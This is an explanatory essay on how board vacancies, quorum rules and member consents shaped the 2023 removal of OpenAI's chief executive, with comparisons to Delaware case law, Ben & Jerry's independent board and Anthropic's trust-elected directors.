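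The four members delegated all of the NLRB's powers to a group of three, one of whom was about to leave. The statute allowed such a delegation and set the group's quorum at two. When the third member's term ended on December 31, the remaining two continued to act as a quorum of the group. They decided almost 600 cases in 27 months. New Process Steel lost two of those cases and challenged the members' authority.

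In *New Process Steel, L. P. v. NLRB* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that two members of a three-member group could not act for the NLRB once the third seat was empty. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that having enough members for a quorum does not establish that the larger body is properly constituted. Two members could decide a case if the third was disqualified from it, because the group still had three members.

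The government pointed to a clause under which a vacancy does not impair the remaining members' right to use the NLRB's powers. Stevens read the clause as applying only while the NLRB still had the three members it needed for a quorum. Otherwise, he reasoned, a third person could join a group one minute before her term expired, and two members could then run the agency indefinitely. The government also argued that Congress wanted the agency to work efficiently. The majority replied that Congress could have kept the quorum of two, which it raised to three in 1947.

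The ruling interprets a federal labor statute, so it does not bind a Delaware corporation. A Delaware board that expects to lose its quorum may have more success with delegation, because a committee's quorum depends on how many directors are then serving on it. A nine-seat board about to fall to four directors could appoint a committee while it still had five, and the committee could then handle much of the board's ordinary business.

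Even so, appointing a committee whose members were about to leave would be risky. In Farley's case, Laster reasoned that a two-member committee still needed both members to act, even though one had resigned years earlier.

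## How four directors could remove OpenAI's chief executive in 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit began 2023 with nine directors. By mid-July three outside directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, had resigned, and nobody had replaced them. The remaining six were Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who worked for the company, and Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, who did not.

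### Three resignations

The day after OpenAI announced Altman's dismissal, Loeber (2023) pieced together the board's history in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, using tax filings, archived web pages and LinkedIn profiles. Hoffman left in January, citing possible conflicts with his investments, but the news came out only in March. Zilis resigned on March 23, for reasons Loeber could not establish. Hurd resigned on July 13 to concentrate on his presidential campaign, which he ended in October.

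A commenter on Loeber's essay, citing the news site Semafor, gave a different account of two of these departures. The commenter said that Altman had forced Hoffman out, and that Zilis left after Elon Musk, with whom she has children, broke a contract between Twitter and OpenAI and began to criticize OpenAI heavily. Both claims are second-hand. Hurd's reason is easier to accept, because OpenAI's charter bars the nonprofit from intervening in a political campaign on behalf of any candidate. The ban doesn't cover directors' private activities, but those would have been hard to separate from the organization's if a director were running for president.

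The reason the seats stayed empty is less clear. D'Angelo joined about two months after Musk left in February 2018. But by the time of the vote on Altman, Hoffman had been gone for about ten months, Zilis for nearly eight and Hurd for four. Loeber wondered whether the directors were deadlocked over whom to appoint. The commenter thought so, citing reports in *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* of a stalemate.

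Sworn testimony has not settled the question. When lawyers in *Musk v. Altman* questioned Sutskever in October 2025, he remembered a rapid series of departures but not who had left or why. Toner testified that Altman had manipulated the board's processes, but it is unclear whether that included the choice of new directors.

A stalemate would at least be consistent with the board's size after mid-July, when it had six directors and a three-to-three split would defeat a candidate. From late March to mid-July the board had seven directors, so a yes-or-no vote in which all of them took part could not have tied.

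### The 2016 bylaws

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit filed with California's attorney general, includes bylaws that took effect on January 4, 2016. They allow one to seven directors and let the members set the exact number. The members may fill a vacancy but have no deadline, so OpenAI could leave three seats empty for months without breaking this rule.

Under these bylaws the directors are the members, and a person's membership begins and ends with their seat on the board. The same people therefore make decisions both as directors and as members, and the voting rules differ between the two roles.

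The members have the exclusive right to elect and remove directors, set the number of seats and amend the bylaws. They can remove a director at any time, with or without cause. They can also do this without a meeting or prior notice if a majority of all the members sign a written consent.

The directors run the organization and can dismiss its officers. A quorum is a majority of the directors "then in office", so vacant seats do not count. A majority of those present decides. Every director must sign for the board to act by written consent. Otherwise the board must hold a meeting and give each director at least 48 hours' notice, or four days' notice if it is sent by mail.

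The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* correctly reported that the bylaws let a majority of board members add or remove colleagues. They hold this power as members of the nonprofit corporation rather than as directors, which is why a majority of signatures is enough.

### From six directors to four

Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that on November 16, 2023, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. OpenAI announced the change the next day.

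The board had six directors before the removals, and the 2016 bylaws required every director to sign a board consent for it to be valid. The document signed by four directors was therefore a valid consent only if neither Altman nor Brockman was still a director when it took effect.

The bylaws gave them a way to become the entire board:

1. Acting as members, the four sign a consent that removes Altman and Brockman as directors. There are six members, so four signatures are a majority.
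2. Acting as the only remaining directors, the same four sign a unanimous consent that dismisses Altman as chief executive and appoints Murati.

Field does not identify the document that took Altman and Brockman off the board, so the first step is inferred from the bylaws. Other evidence is consistent with this inference. Brockman chaired the board but did not know that a meeting to fire Altman would take place, according to a post described by Fortune (2023). A proper board meeting would have required notice to him if he was still a director. When OpenAI announced the dismissal, it listed only the four signers as its board.

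Loeber instead describes two surprise board meetings on November 17, one at which the board fired Altman and another, minutes later, at which it removed Brockman as a director. But the 2016 bylaws let the board remove a director only if the charter allowed it. The charter in the same filing has no such provision, so only the members could remove a director. If the four had already signed as members, the conversations on November 17 may only have informed Altman and Brockman of the result.

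The four could have signed both documents in one sitting. Delaware allows advance consent, so the order of signing did not matter as long as the removals took effect first. The members' consent also had to reach the corporation's main office, its secretary or its registered office in Delaware. The 2015 charter lists a commercial agent's address in Wilmington as the registered office, so delivery there would have met the requirement without alerting anyone at OpenAI's own offices.

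The four also had enough votes to dismiss Altman at an ordinary board meeting. Any two directors could call one, and the notice had to state the date, place and time but not the subject. Even with all six directors present, the motion would have passed four to two. Altman would have lost his job but kept his board seat until the members removed him.

Altman would also have had two days' warning of a meeting. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct and sent it only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. Sutskever testified that Altman would have found a way to make their discussions disappear if he had learned of them. The four directors avoided that risk by acting through member consent instead of calling a meeting.

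All four directors had to sign, because three signatures would have been only half of the six-member board and not enough to remove a director. At a meeting attended by all six, removal would also have required four votes.

Four directors could have used the same rule to remove Toner a few weeks earlier. In October 2023 she published an article that, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. He testified that he had discussed with Altman whether she should be asked to leave the board, and that at one point he had supported the idea. To remove her, he and Altman would have needed signatures from two more directors.

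Each removal makes the next one easier, because someone who leaves the board also stops being a member. After Altman's removal, five members remained, and three signatures could remove Brockman. Three of the remaining four members could then have removed the fourth, and two of those three could have removed the third. Investors had no vote at any stage, and The Economist described the board as "answerable only to itself".

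### Which rules applied in 2023

The 2016 bylaws allow at most seven directors, yet OpenAI's tax filing for 2019 lists eight, and nine were serving at the start of 2023. The members more likely raised the limit than ignored it, since a majority of them could amend the bylaws by signing a consent. They could have changed the rules on quorum, removal or consent at the same time.

The job titles are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The 2016 bylaws make the nonprofit's president its chief executive, but in 2023 Brockman was president and Altman was chief executive. Those may have been their titles in the operating company, in which case they would not conflict with the nonprofit's rule.

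These calculations therefore apply to November 2023 only if the relevant clauses were still in force. The known events suggest that they were, or that similar clauses had replaced them. The four directors acted without Brockman's knowledge, and all four signed the dismissal, as the old rules would have required.

If the limit of seven directors had never been raised, someone could have argued that Toner never validly held a seat, because the board already had more than seven directors when she joined in September 2021. Without her, the board would have had five directors before the removals, and the signatures of D'Angelo, McCauley and Sutskever would still have been a majority. But McCauley's seat could be open to the same objection. The 2018 tax filing lists her on a board of exactly seven, but it omits Hoffman, who had joined that March according to his LinkedIn profile.

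The founding documents also contradict each other. The certificate of incorporation that OpenAI filed in December 2015 says the corporation "shall not have any members". Less than four weeks later, the bylaws made every director a member and devoted two articles to membership. The founders evidently meant the directors to have the powers of members, but the certificate overrides the bylaws where the two conflict.

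Altman or Brockman could have used this contradiction to contest the removals. If the nonprofit had no members, nobody could remove a director by member consent, and the charter did not let the board remove one either. Both men would then have remained directors, and the document dismissing Altman would have needed their signatures.

Even if that argument had succeeded, it might have saved Altman's job for only a few days. The four could have given 48 hours' notice, held a board meeting and voted four to two to dismiss him. Altman and Brockman would have kept their board seats, at least until the next annual election. A later amendment to the charter may also have removed the contradiction.

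*Musk v. Altman* did not resolve any of these questions. The 2023 removal came up mainly as evidence of how Altman dealt with the board. The jury was only advisory, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* explains, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims.

### The same vote on a larger board

The table shows how many signatures the members would have needed to remove a director at each board size, assuming a majority of members was always enough.

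| Directors in office | Signatures needed to remove a director |
|---|---|
| 9 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 |

On the full board of nine, the four directors would have needed a fifth signature, and they would still have needed it after Hoffman's departure left eight. The number of signatures required fell to four when Zilis resigned on March 23, so from then on any four directors could remove the others. Hurd's resignation in July did not lower the number further.

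Loeber argues that the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed or been suitably replaced. The count of signatures does not support this, because four directors would still have been a majority on a board of seven.

A seventh director could have complicated the second step. With Altman and Brockman removed, five directors would have remained, and a written consent dismissing Altman as chief executive would have needed the fifth director's signature. If that director had refused, the other four could have called a meeting and won the vote four to one, or removed the fifth director by another member consent. A refusal might therefore have delayed the dismissal by two days, though Altman would already have been off the board.

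A seventh director might have changed a colleague's mind or warned Altman, but nobody can tell that from the number of seats. Two more directors would have changed the arithmetic, because the four would have been half of a board of eight and would have needed a fifth person to sign.

The quorum clause had limited importance, but it would have mattered if the members had authorized nine seats. Without the clause, Delaware's default would then have required five directors at a meeting. Altman and Brockman could have prevented the vote by staying away, since only four other directors were in office.

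Removing the two men first would not have been enough to solve this. With a quorum of five, the remaining four directors could not have met as a board or, after the ruling in Farley's case, acted by signature. But they would still have had their powers as members. With one more document, they could have either reduced the nine seats to seven, which would have lowered the quorum to four, or elected a fifth director.

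It is also unclear whether the board still had nine authorized seats. Fortune (2023) described it as having six, but a journalist counting the directors in office would also have reached six, so the article does not show that the members had formally reduced the number of seats. If they had done so after the resignations, there were no vacancies in November, and the default quorum would have been four anyway.

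### Whether the empty seats made the difference

Sutskever's testimony is the best evidence that the departures mattered. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year. In his deposition, he said that he had not thought removal was feasible at first. He was waiting until a majority of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman, and the series of departures created that majority.

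This is one director's view of his colleagues. It shows that the board's size and makeup influenced when he raised the matter, but not how Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd would have voted. One of them might have provided the fifth signature that a larger board would have required.

The departures did not produce the vote by themselves. Hurd resigned four months before the dismissal. According to Field, Toner testified that concerns from Murati and Sutskever had materially advanced the board's own concerns. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that Toner also told the jury the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, which she described as part of a broader pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight. A board with nine directors could have received the same complaints.

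There is also a good case that the margin was large enough. Four of six directors is two thirds, and the bylaws required only a simple majority. Under Delaware's default rules, three votes, one fewer than in this case, can be enough on a full board of nine if some directors are absent, though opponents who received notice of such a meeting would presumably have attended.

Some critics objected to the board's size or its membership. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* called six directors unusually few for a company reportedly worth $80 billion. Loeber thought three of the six had conflicts of interest. D'Angelo ran Poe, a chat platform that partly competed with OpenAI, and McCauley and Toner sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization that Loeber considered ideological.

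If the board had treated those objections as grounds for recusal, it could not have reached a decision. Altman had an obvious interest in a vote on his own job. If he, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had all withdrawn, only Brockman and Sutskever could have voted, and they were on opposite sides. The 2016 bylaws contain no general rule that directors with a conflict must abstain.

The resignations allowed the four directors to act without a fifth. This did not invalidate their decision under the 2016 rules, which let the seats stay empty indefinitely and let a bare majority remove the minority without warning. The six directors, as members, could have changed either rule at any time.

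### Why the decision did not last

After the removals, the four directors had all the board's powers, and within days they used them again to replace Murati as interim chief executive. According to Toner's testimony, Murati was reluctant to stay on unless the board did more to make its decision legitimate, so the directors appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear. More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all. Murati signed first, and on the morning of November 20 she told Microsoft's chief technology officer that Sutskever had signed too.

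The other three directors kept control after Sutskever changed sides. With four directors in office, the quorum was three, so D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could meet without him and pass a motion by two votes to one. They could no longer act as a board by written consent, because that required his signature. As members, however, they had the three signatures needed to remove him too.

Bringing Altman back required more agreement than keeping him out. If all four directors attended a meeting, reinstatement needed three votes, so at least two of D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had to vote for it. The board had enough votes to uphold its decision as long as those three opposed his return.

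The directors came under pressure from people who had no vote on the board. Fortune's reporters thought Microsoft's greatest leverage was the computing power on which OpenAI's products ran. Sutskever testified that executives told the directors OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the journalist Keach Hagey's book, attributes Altman's reinstatement to the directors' failure to persuade executives and employees that he should go.

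Later that week the directors agreed to reinstate Altman. McCauley, Sutskever and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Sutskever testified two years later that the process leading to the removals had been rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters.

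## Who fills an empty seat, and by when

OpenAI's 2016 bylaws let the members fill a vacancy but set no deadline. Delaware's corporation law sets no deadline either. It gives several groups the power to fill a seat and lets a court step in if they fail, but a board that still has a quorum can leave a seat empty for years.

### Remaining directors, members and stockholders

Under section 223 of the Delaware Code, a majority of the directors in office can fill a vacancy even if they are too few for a quorum, and so can a sole remaining director. As the sole remaining director of Applied Energetics, George Farley could not issue shares by himself, but he could have appointed a second director if anyone had accepted.

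Directors could not always fill a vacancy without a quorum. In December 1922 four directors of a company with nine seats, two of them vacant, met and filled one of the vacancies. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Mecleary v. John S. Mecleary, Inc* (1923) held the meeting illegal because it had no quorum, even though a bylaw required the remaining directors to choose a successor. A later law, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Section 223, Title 8, Delaware Code*, let a majority of the directors in office fill vacancies "though less than a quorum". Seven directors were in office in 1922, so the same four would be a majority and could fill the seat today.

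The section counts directors in office, whether or not they attend. This is how it works on a board with nine seats:

| Directors in office | Votes needed to fill a seat | Can the board do other business? | Can holders of 10% of the voting stock ask for an election? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 3 | Yes, if all five attend | No |
| 4 | 3 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | No | Yes |
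| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |

Filling a seat can take more votes than dismissing a chief executive. With seven directors in office, three votes are enough to dismiss the chief executive at a meeting of five, but adding a new director takes four. When the number in office is even, a tie leaves the seat empty.

Different rules apply when one class of shares elects certain directors, as at Anthropic. If one of those directors leaves, the others elected by the same class choose the successor, and the rest of the board has no vote. If a class elects three directors and two resign, the third can name both replacements. If all three resign, no director can fill the seats, so the holders of that class have to elect new directors.

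In a nonstock corporation, a few members may be able to act for all of them. Unless the charter or bylaws set other numbers, one third of the members are a quorum, and the candidate with the most votes wins a board seat. If nine directors are also the only nine members, three of them could hold a members' meeting and two could elect a new director. If they acted as directors instead, they would need five votes to elect one.

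A company's charter or bylaws can replace section 223's defaults and give the power to fill vacancies to an outside appointer, such as a trust or another nonprofit. They can also leave room for dispute, as in *Klaassen v. Allegro* (Laster, 2013), where a holder of nearly all of a company's common stock claimed to have used written consents to remove two directors, fill their seats and fill a third seat that was already vacant.

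Vacancies make it easier to take over a board. According to Holland, in *Crown EMAK Partners*, a director resigned in December 2009 from a seven-seat board that already had one vacancy. Within three days, a group that included one of the five remaining directors said it had removed two others and filled three seats. If its consents were valid, the group had four of the six directors in office. Because two seats were already empty, the group could have gained a majority by replacing only one director, rather than the three or more it would have had to replace on a full board.

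A planned departure need not leave a vacancy. If a director resigns effective on a future date, the whole board, including that director, can vote on a successor who takes over when the resignation takes effect. A nine-seat board with five directors in office can keep its quorum this way. But a director leaving for a rival could help choose the replacement, unless the bylaws prevent it.

### What a court can do when nobody acts

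If a corporation has no directors left, any officer or stockholder can call a stockholders' meeting or ask the Court of Chancery to order an election. That works poorly for a nonprofit whose directors are its only members, because once the last director leaves, nobody can vote. The attorney general or a court would presumably have to find another way to appoint a board.

The court can also intervene when a few remaining directors are choosing most of their colleagues. If four directors remain on a nine-seat board, three of them can fill the five vacancies and so choose a majority of the board. Under section 223(c), holders of at least 10% of the voting stock can ask the court to order an election for those seats, including any the directors have already filled. Fox Rothschild's *DGCL Section 223* calls the section an "invaluable remedy" for stockholders. But the court may refuse, and Shannon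 and Kelly describe the provision in *Canmore Consultants Ltd. v. L.O.M. Medical International, Inc* as a limited exception to the directors' power.

The order of appointments could matter, because the test is whether the directors in office are less than a majority of the whole board when they fill a seat. If the four directors appoint one person first, the five then in office are a majority again. As the section is worded, a stockholder could challenge that first appointment but perhaps not the next four.

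Directors might also try to add seats and fill them with allies. *Chancery Court Employs Context Driven Analysis in Adopting Nuanced Interpretations* (2021) discusses a case in which Vice Chancellor Laster had to decide when a board with too few members for a quorum is barred from doing this. The power to fill seats without a quorum therefore does not let a board enlarge itself without limit.

Delaware comes closest to a deadline in its rules on annual elections. At a company with stockholders, any stockholder or director can ask the court to order an annual meeting once 30 days have passed since the date set for it, or 13 months since the last meeting if no date was set. Whoever attends the court-ordered meeting is a quorum, so opponents cannot block it by staying away. Missing the date does not invalidate what the company does in the meantime. At a nonstock corporation, any member can make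 the same request, and the statute sets no waiting period.

Section 226 lets the court appoint a custodian, an outsider who normally keeps the business running, if the directors are too divided to act, the division threatens irreparable injury to the business, and the stockholders cannot end it. A vacancy alone is not enough. For example, four directors who agree with one another but leave five seats empty are not divided. Two directors who cannot agree on a third might qualify, however, particularly if they are also the only members. When the corporation is a charity, whoever applies must send the application to Delaware's attorney general within a week.

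### Directors who stay after their terms end

The rule that keeps Delaware directors in their seats after their terms expire is more than a century old. In the 1923 case, the Delaware Court of Chancery quoted it from a statute then in force. A director who stays on this way, often called a holdover director, still votes and counts toward the quorum. If all five terms on a five-seat board expired on the same day and nobody held an election, the board would still have five directors.

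The rule lets a company keep operating after a missed election, but it also removes much of the pressure to hold one, so directors who expect to lose can benefit from delay. Stockholders can then use the 30-day rule, or ask for a custodian if they have met but were too evenly divided to elect successors.

Holdover does not keep a seat filled when a director dies, resigns or is removed. It would not preserve a majority if one of its members resigned the day before an election, because that seat would be vacant.

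### Rules that set a deadline

Stock exchanges set time limits for filling only some seats. Nasdaq's Rule 5605 requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and an audit committee of at least three members to oversee the accounts. If a single vacancy puts a company in breach of either requirement, it has a cure period in which to comply, which ends at the next annual meeting or one year after the vacancy, whichever comes first. If the meeting falls within 180 days of the vacancy, the company has 180 days from the vacancy instead.

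If a Nasdaq company holds its annual meeting every June 1 and an audit committee member resigns on February 1, the company has until July 31 to replace that person. If the resignation comes on July 1, it has until the following June 1, 11 months later. The company must notify Nasdaq immediately, and if it misses the deadline, Nasdaq can begin to delist its shares.

The New York Stock Exchange has similar requirements for independent directors and audit committees but no general cure period for a vacancy. The chief executive must promptly report a breach in writing, and the exchange can publish a reprimand or, in a serious case, suspend or delist the shares. If an audit committee member stops being independent for reasons outside that person's reasonable control, a federal rule lets either exchange allow the member to stay until the next annual meeting or for one year, whichever is sooner.

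Newly listed companies on either exchange have a year to reach an independent majority. None of these rules requires a company to fill every seat. A nine-seat board with seven independent directors and a full audit committee can leave its other two seats empty.

Since 2023, Regulation 17(1E) of the Indian securities regulator's listing rules has required listed companies to fill a director's vacant seat as soon as possible and within three months. If the end of a director's term would leave the board in breach of the composition rules, the company must fill the seat by the day it becomes vacant. A later amendment allows six months when a government body or regulator has to approve the appointment. No deadline applies if the board meets the composition rules without filling the seat.

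Under the regulator's schedule of fines, the exchanges charge 5,000 rupees for each day a board's composition breaks the rules. A ninety-day breach would cost 450,000 rupees, or about $5,000. A large company could easily afford that, so the threat of further sanctions for repeated breaches, such as a suspension of trading, probably matters more.

English charities often restrict what a depleted board can do rather than set a deadline for filling its seats. Under the Charity Commission's model articles for charitable companies, trustees who number fewer than the quorum may act only to fill vacancies or call a general meeting, so they cannot approve a budget or sell a building. The clause sets no deadline for acting, but the Commission can appoint trustees itself when vacancies leave a charity unable to apply for help.

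### How Ben & Jerry's lost its independent directors

In 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream maker known for its political activism. Unilever agreed to keep a separate board with authority over the brand's social mission. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), this board had eleven seats, two for Unilever's appointees and nine for independent directors. The independent directors elected their own successors, and Unilever could remove them only if a majority of them asked it to.

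By late 2025 Ben & Jerry's board had eight members, six of them independent. If the board still had eleven authorized seats, three of the independent seats were vacant. In December Unilever separated its ice cream brands into the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws so that directors who had served more than nine years could not be re-elected for 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *Ben & Jerry’s ousts board chair Mittal as it sets new term limits*, 2025). The new limit removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors.

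The other three independent directors left on January 1, 2026, after they did not certify Magnum's new code of conduct, according to CFO Brew's *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben & Jerry’s board* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that the two remaining board members both had links to the parent company. In less than a month, independent directors had gone from holding six of the board's eight votes to holding none of its two.

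Under the merger agreement, the independent directors picked the candidates for their own seats. Losing the last independent director therefore mattered more than losing the five before, because a single one still in office could have argued for a right to name the rest. Once none remained, Magnum planned to appoint an independent chair who would then choose other directors. ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026) reports that the company's critics said this violated the agreement.

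Ben & Jerry’s Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief filed jointly with the former directors, alleges that they had already nominated Chris Miller, a longtime employee, to the board. It alleges that Magnum's chief executive called the appointment "excellent news", but that Magnum rejected Miller days later under bylaws it had adopted after his appointment and applied retroactively.

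The two sides also argued about quorum. The *Reply Memorandum of Law in Further Support* (2026) from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation says the new bylaws let the board meet without any independent directors. It also shows that Magnum's side had questioned whether the old board had a quorum when it voted to fund the foundation.

The merger agreement says the owner may remove a director only at the written request of a majority of that director's class. Magnum's side argued that it had lawfully amended the bylaws on eligibility. The former directors replied that disqualifying a director amounts to removal. In August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed most of the lawsuit and held that the independent directors could not sue on the company's behalf over appointments and removals. But he let them challenge the new eligibility rules (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever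 of silencing social activism*).

Five days later Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors, Nora Benavidez, Michael McAfee and Eva Schulte (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). All the independent seats had been empty for nearly eight months. Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, reports that co-founder Ben Cohen considers the appointments improper, while a company spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement.

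Magnum says the board needed to change because Mittal was "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal has sued Magnum and Unilever for defamation. Even if Magnum is right about her, that would not settle who was entitled to choose her successor.

Fried and Reiter compare Ben & Jerry's with OpenAI and Anthropic because all three let people whom investors did not choose put a mission ahead of profit. Their main worry is that such people can harm investors and their own mission, and are hard to remove. They point to the Ben & Jerry's board's attempt to end sales in Israeli-occupied territory, after which Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell there. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.)

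The events of December 2025 complicate that argument. The independent directors resisted Unilever for more than four years, but lost their seats within weeks once the owner changed the eligibility rules. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that this might make the directors accountable to the owner after all, but answer that the legality of the change is disputed. For a mission-driven board, the power to set qualifications can matter as much as the power to fill seats. If investors or a parent company can change the qualifications on their own, a promise not to remove directors offers limited protection.

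The comparison with OpenAI has limits. Ben & Jerry's independent directors had authority over only part of the business, and a single stockholder owned the company. OpenAI's nonprofit has no stockholder who could amend its bylaws. But Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that people who design a board should imagine successors less congenial than its current members, and that advice applies to both organizations.

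### Clauses a small board could adopt

A fixed deadline would stop a board from leaving seats open out of habit or because the current majority prefers the existing balance of votes. Suppose OpenAI's bylaws had required its members to fill each vacancy within six months. The deadline would have been July 2023 for Reid Hoffman's seat and September for Shivon Zilis's. If the members had met both deadlines, the board would have had eight directors in November, and the four who removed Sam Altman would have needed the support of a fifth.

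The members might also have missed the deadlines because the board was deadlocked over candidates, so the clause has to specify what happens next. If a missed deadline makes every later decision invalid, an opponent can paralyze the organization by blocking each nominee. If it has no consequence, the board can ignore the deadline. Delaware's rule on late annual meetings avoids both problems by keeping the company's acts valid but letting someone go to court.

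A deadline can also force a hasty choice. A board that had as much trouble recruiting as Farley did, and only two weeks left, might appoint a friend of the chief executive, or someone whose conflicts of interest it has not had time to check. That director could then serve for years, especially on a board that elects its own members. One remedy is to let the board extend the deadline once, by a supermajority and with published reasons. Another is to make anyone appointed in the final weeks an interim director, who must leave after six months unless the board re-elects them.

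A fallback appointer takes over if the usual one misses the deadline. This prevents the problem at Ben & Jerry's, where the people entitled to choose new independent directors had all gone. The fallback appointer could be a court, a public official or another nonprofit. But anyone who gains the power to appoint when the board fails to fill a seat has a reason to obstruct the board. For example, a chief executive who sat on the board and could fill a seat after 90 days might reject every candidate until then. The fallback appointer should therefore have no vote in the original choice. It also needs a successor, because a trust or committee can have vacancies too.

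Boards could shorten the search by approving a reserve list of candidates in advance. The first eligible person on the list would take the next vacant seat. Section 223 applies unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise, so a Delaware corporation appears to be able to adopt this system in either document. A reserve list would be most useful after several sudden departures, when the remaining directors may be too few for a quorum and too busy to recruit.

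Reserve lists go out of date. A candidate who was independent in January may work for a competitor by June, or may no longer want the job. Renewing the list each year and checking again for conflicts before anyone takes a seat would help with this. A list also lets an old majority choose directors for a board it no longer controls, and lets a faction see who would replace each colleague it removes. To limit these uses, the clause could exclude seats that the directors or members have emptied by removal.

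A board can freeze major decisions until it has enough directors, instead of hurrying the appointment. The English charity clause is a strict version of this rule. A narrower clause might bar a seven-seat board from approving a merger, changing its bylaws or selling control with fewer than six directors in office. This would prevent two or three people from using a series of resignations to remake the organization.

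However, a freeze gives dissenters a new way to block a decision. If two of seven directors expect to lose a merger vote, they can resign and leave the board one short of the six it needs. The other five can end the freeze by filling a seat, but only if they have the power to appoint. If an outside body holds that power, it can prolong the freeze by waiting. At an AI developer, the clause should also leave the board free to halt the release of a dangerous model. It is harder to decide whether the clause should cover dismissing a chief executive. A freeze at fewer than seven directors would have stopped the removal of Altman in 2023, but it would also protect a chief executive whom the board had urgent reasons to dismiss.

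Automatic reduction lowers the quorum by abolishing any seat that stays vacant too long. With seven authorized seats and four directors in office, all four must attend and three must agree. If the three empty seats lapse, only three directors must attend and two can make a decision. The board is then less likely to lack a quorum, but the remaining directors gain power by failing to recruit. A minimum size of six seats would limit this, because a decision would still take at least three votes.

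Reduction is even riskier when different groups elect different seats. Suppose a mission trust elects four of seven directors and investors elect three. If two of the trust's seats fall vacant, the investors' directors have a three-to-two majority until the trust fills a seat. If the two seats lapse, that majority becomes permanent unless someone changes the bylaws or charter to restore the seats. The clause could exempt the trust's seats, but the board would then have to include them when calculating the quorum, even while they were empty.

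## Empty seats at Anthropic, on its board and on the trust that elects it

Anthropic's board has seven seats, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the directors for four of them. One of those four seats fell vacant in May 2026, when Jay Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent, stepped down. Two of the trust's own five trustee seats were empty in August, and one was still empty in late October, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public.

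### Who elects whom

Anthropic has some influence over who becomes a trustee. Its board picked the first five trustees in 2023. When Anthropic announced the later appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, it said that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic".

The trust elects the Class T directors, using a share that carries no claim on profits. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, used the charter then in force to work out the rest of the board. Holders of common stock elected two directors, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei. Holders of preferred stock, the kind that investors in private companies usually buy, elected Yasmin Razavi.

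Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the company's filing for its public offering, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can advise, but their main power is to choose and remove directors, and that power is weaker while a Class T seat is empty.

### From one seat in five to four in seven

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as electing a gradually increasing number of directors. The original plan gave it one of five board seats, then two, then three, with each step depending on dates and on how much money Anthropic had raised. Regardless of fundraising, the trust was to elect a majority within four years.

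Anthropic said it was going slowly so that it could correct an experimental structure, and because it thought a young company works best with simple governance and few stakeholders. It expected outside checks to matter more as its effects on society grew.

A bare majority of the seats would not have let the Class T directors decide every question. According to loops, earlier versions of the charter required the approval of either 61% of the directors or the investors' director for certain matters listed in a confidential agreement. Three directors out of five is 60%, so three Class T directors would have needed one more vote. Four out of seven, about 57%, would also have been too few. The version Anthropic adopted in September 2026 no longer contained this rule, though loops suspected that a separate agreement with investors still gave their director some special powers.

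By 2026 the board had seven seats, four of them for the trust. The table follows both bodies.

| Date | Change | Position afterward |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic presents the first five trustees | 5 trustees, no Class T director |
| May 2024 | Kreps joins the board | 1 Class T director |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins the board | 2 Class T directors |
| February 13, 2026 | Chris Liddell joins the board | 3 Class T directors out of 6 in office |
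| April 14, 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joins the board | 4 Class T directors out of 7 |
| May 22, 2026 | Kreps leaves the board | 3 Class T directors out of 6 |
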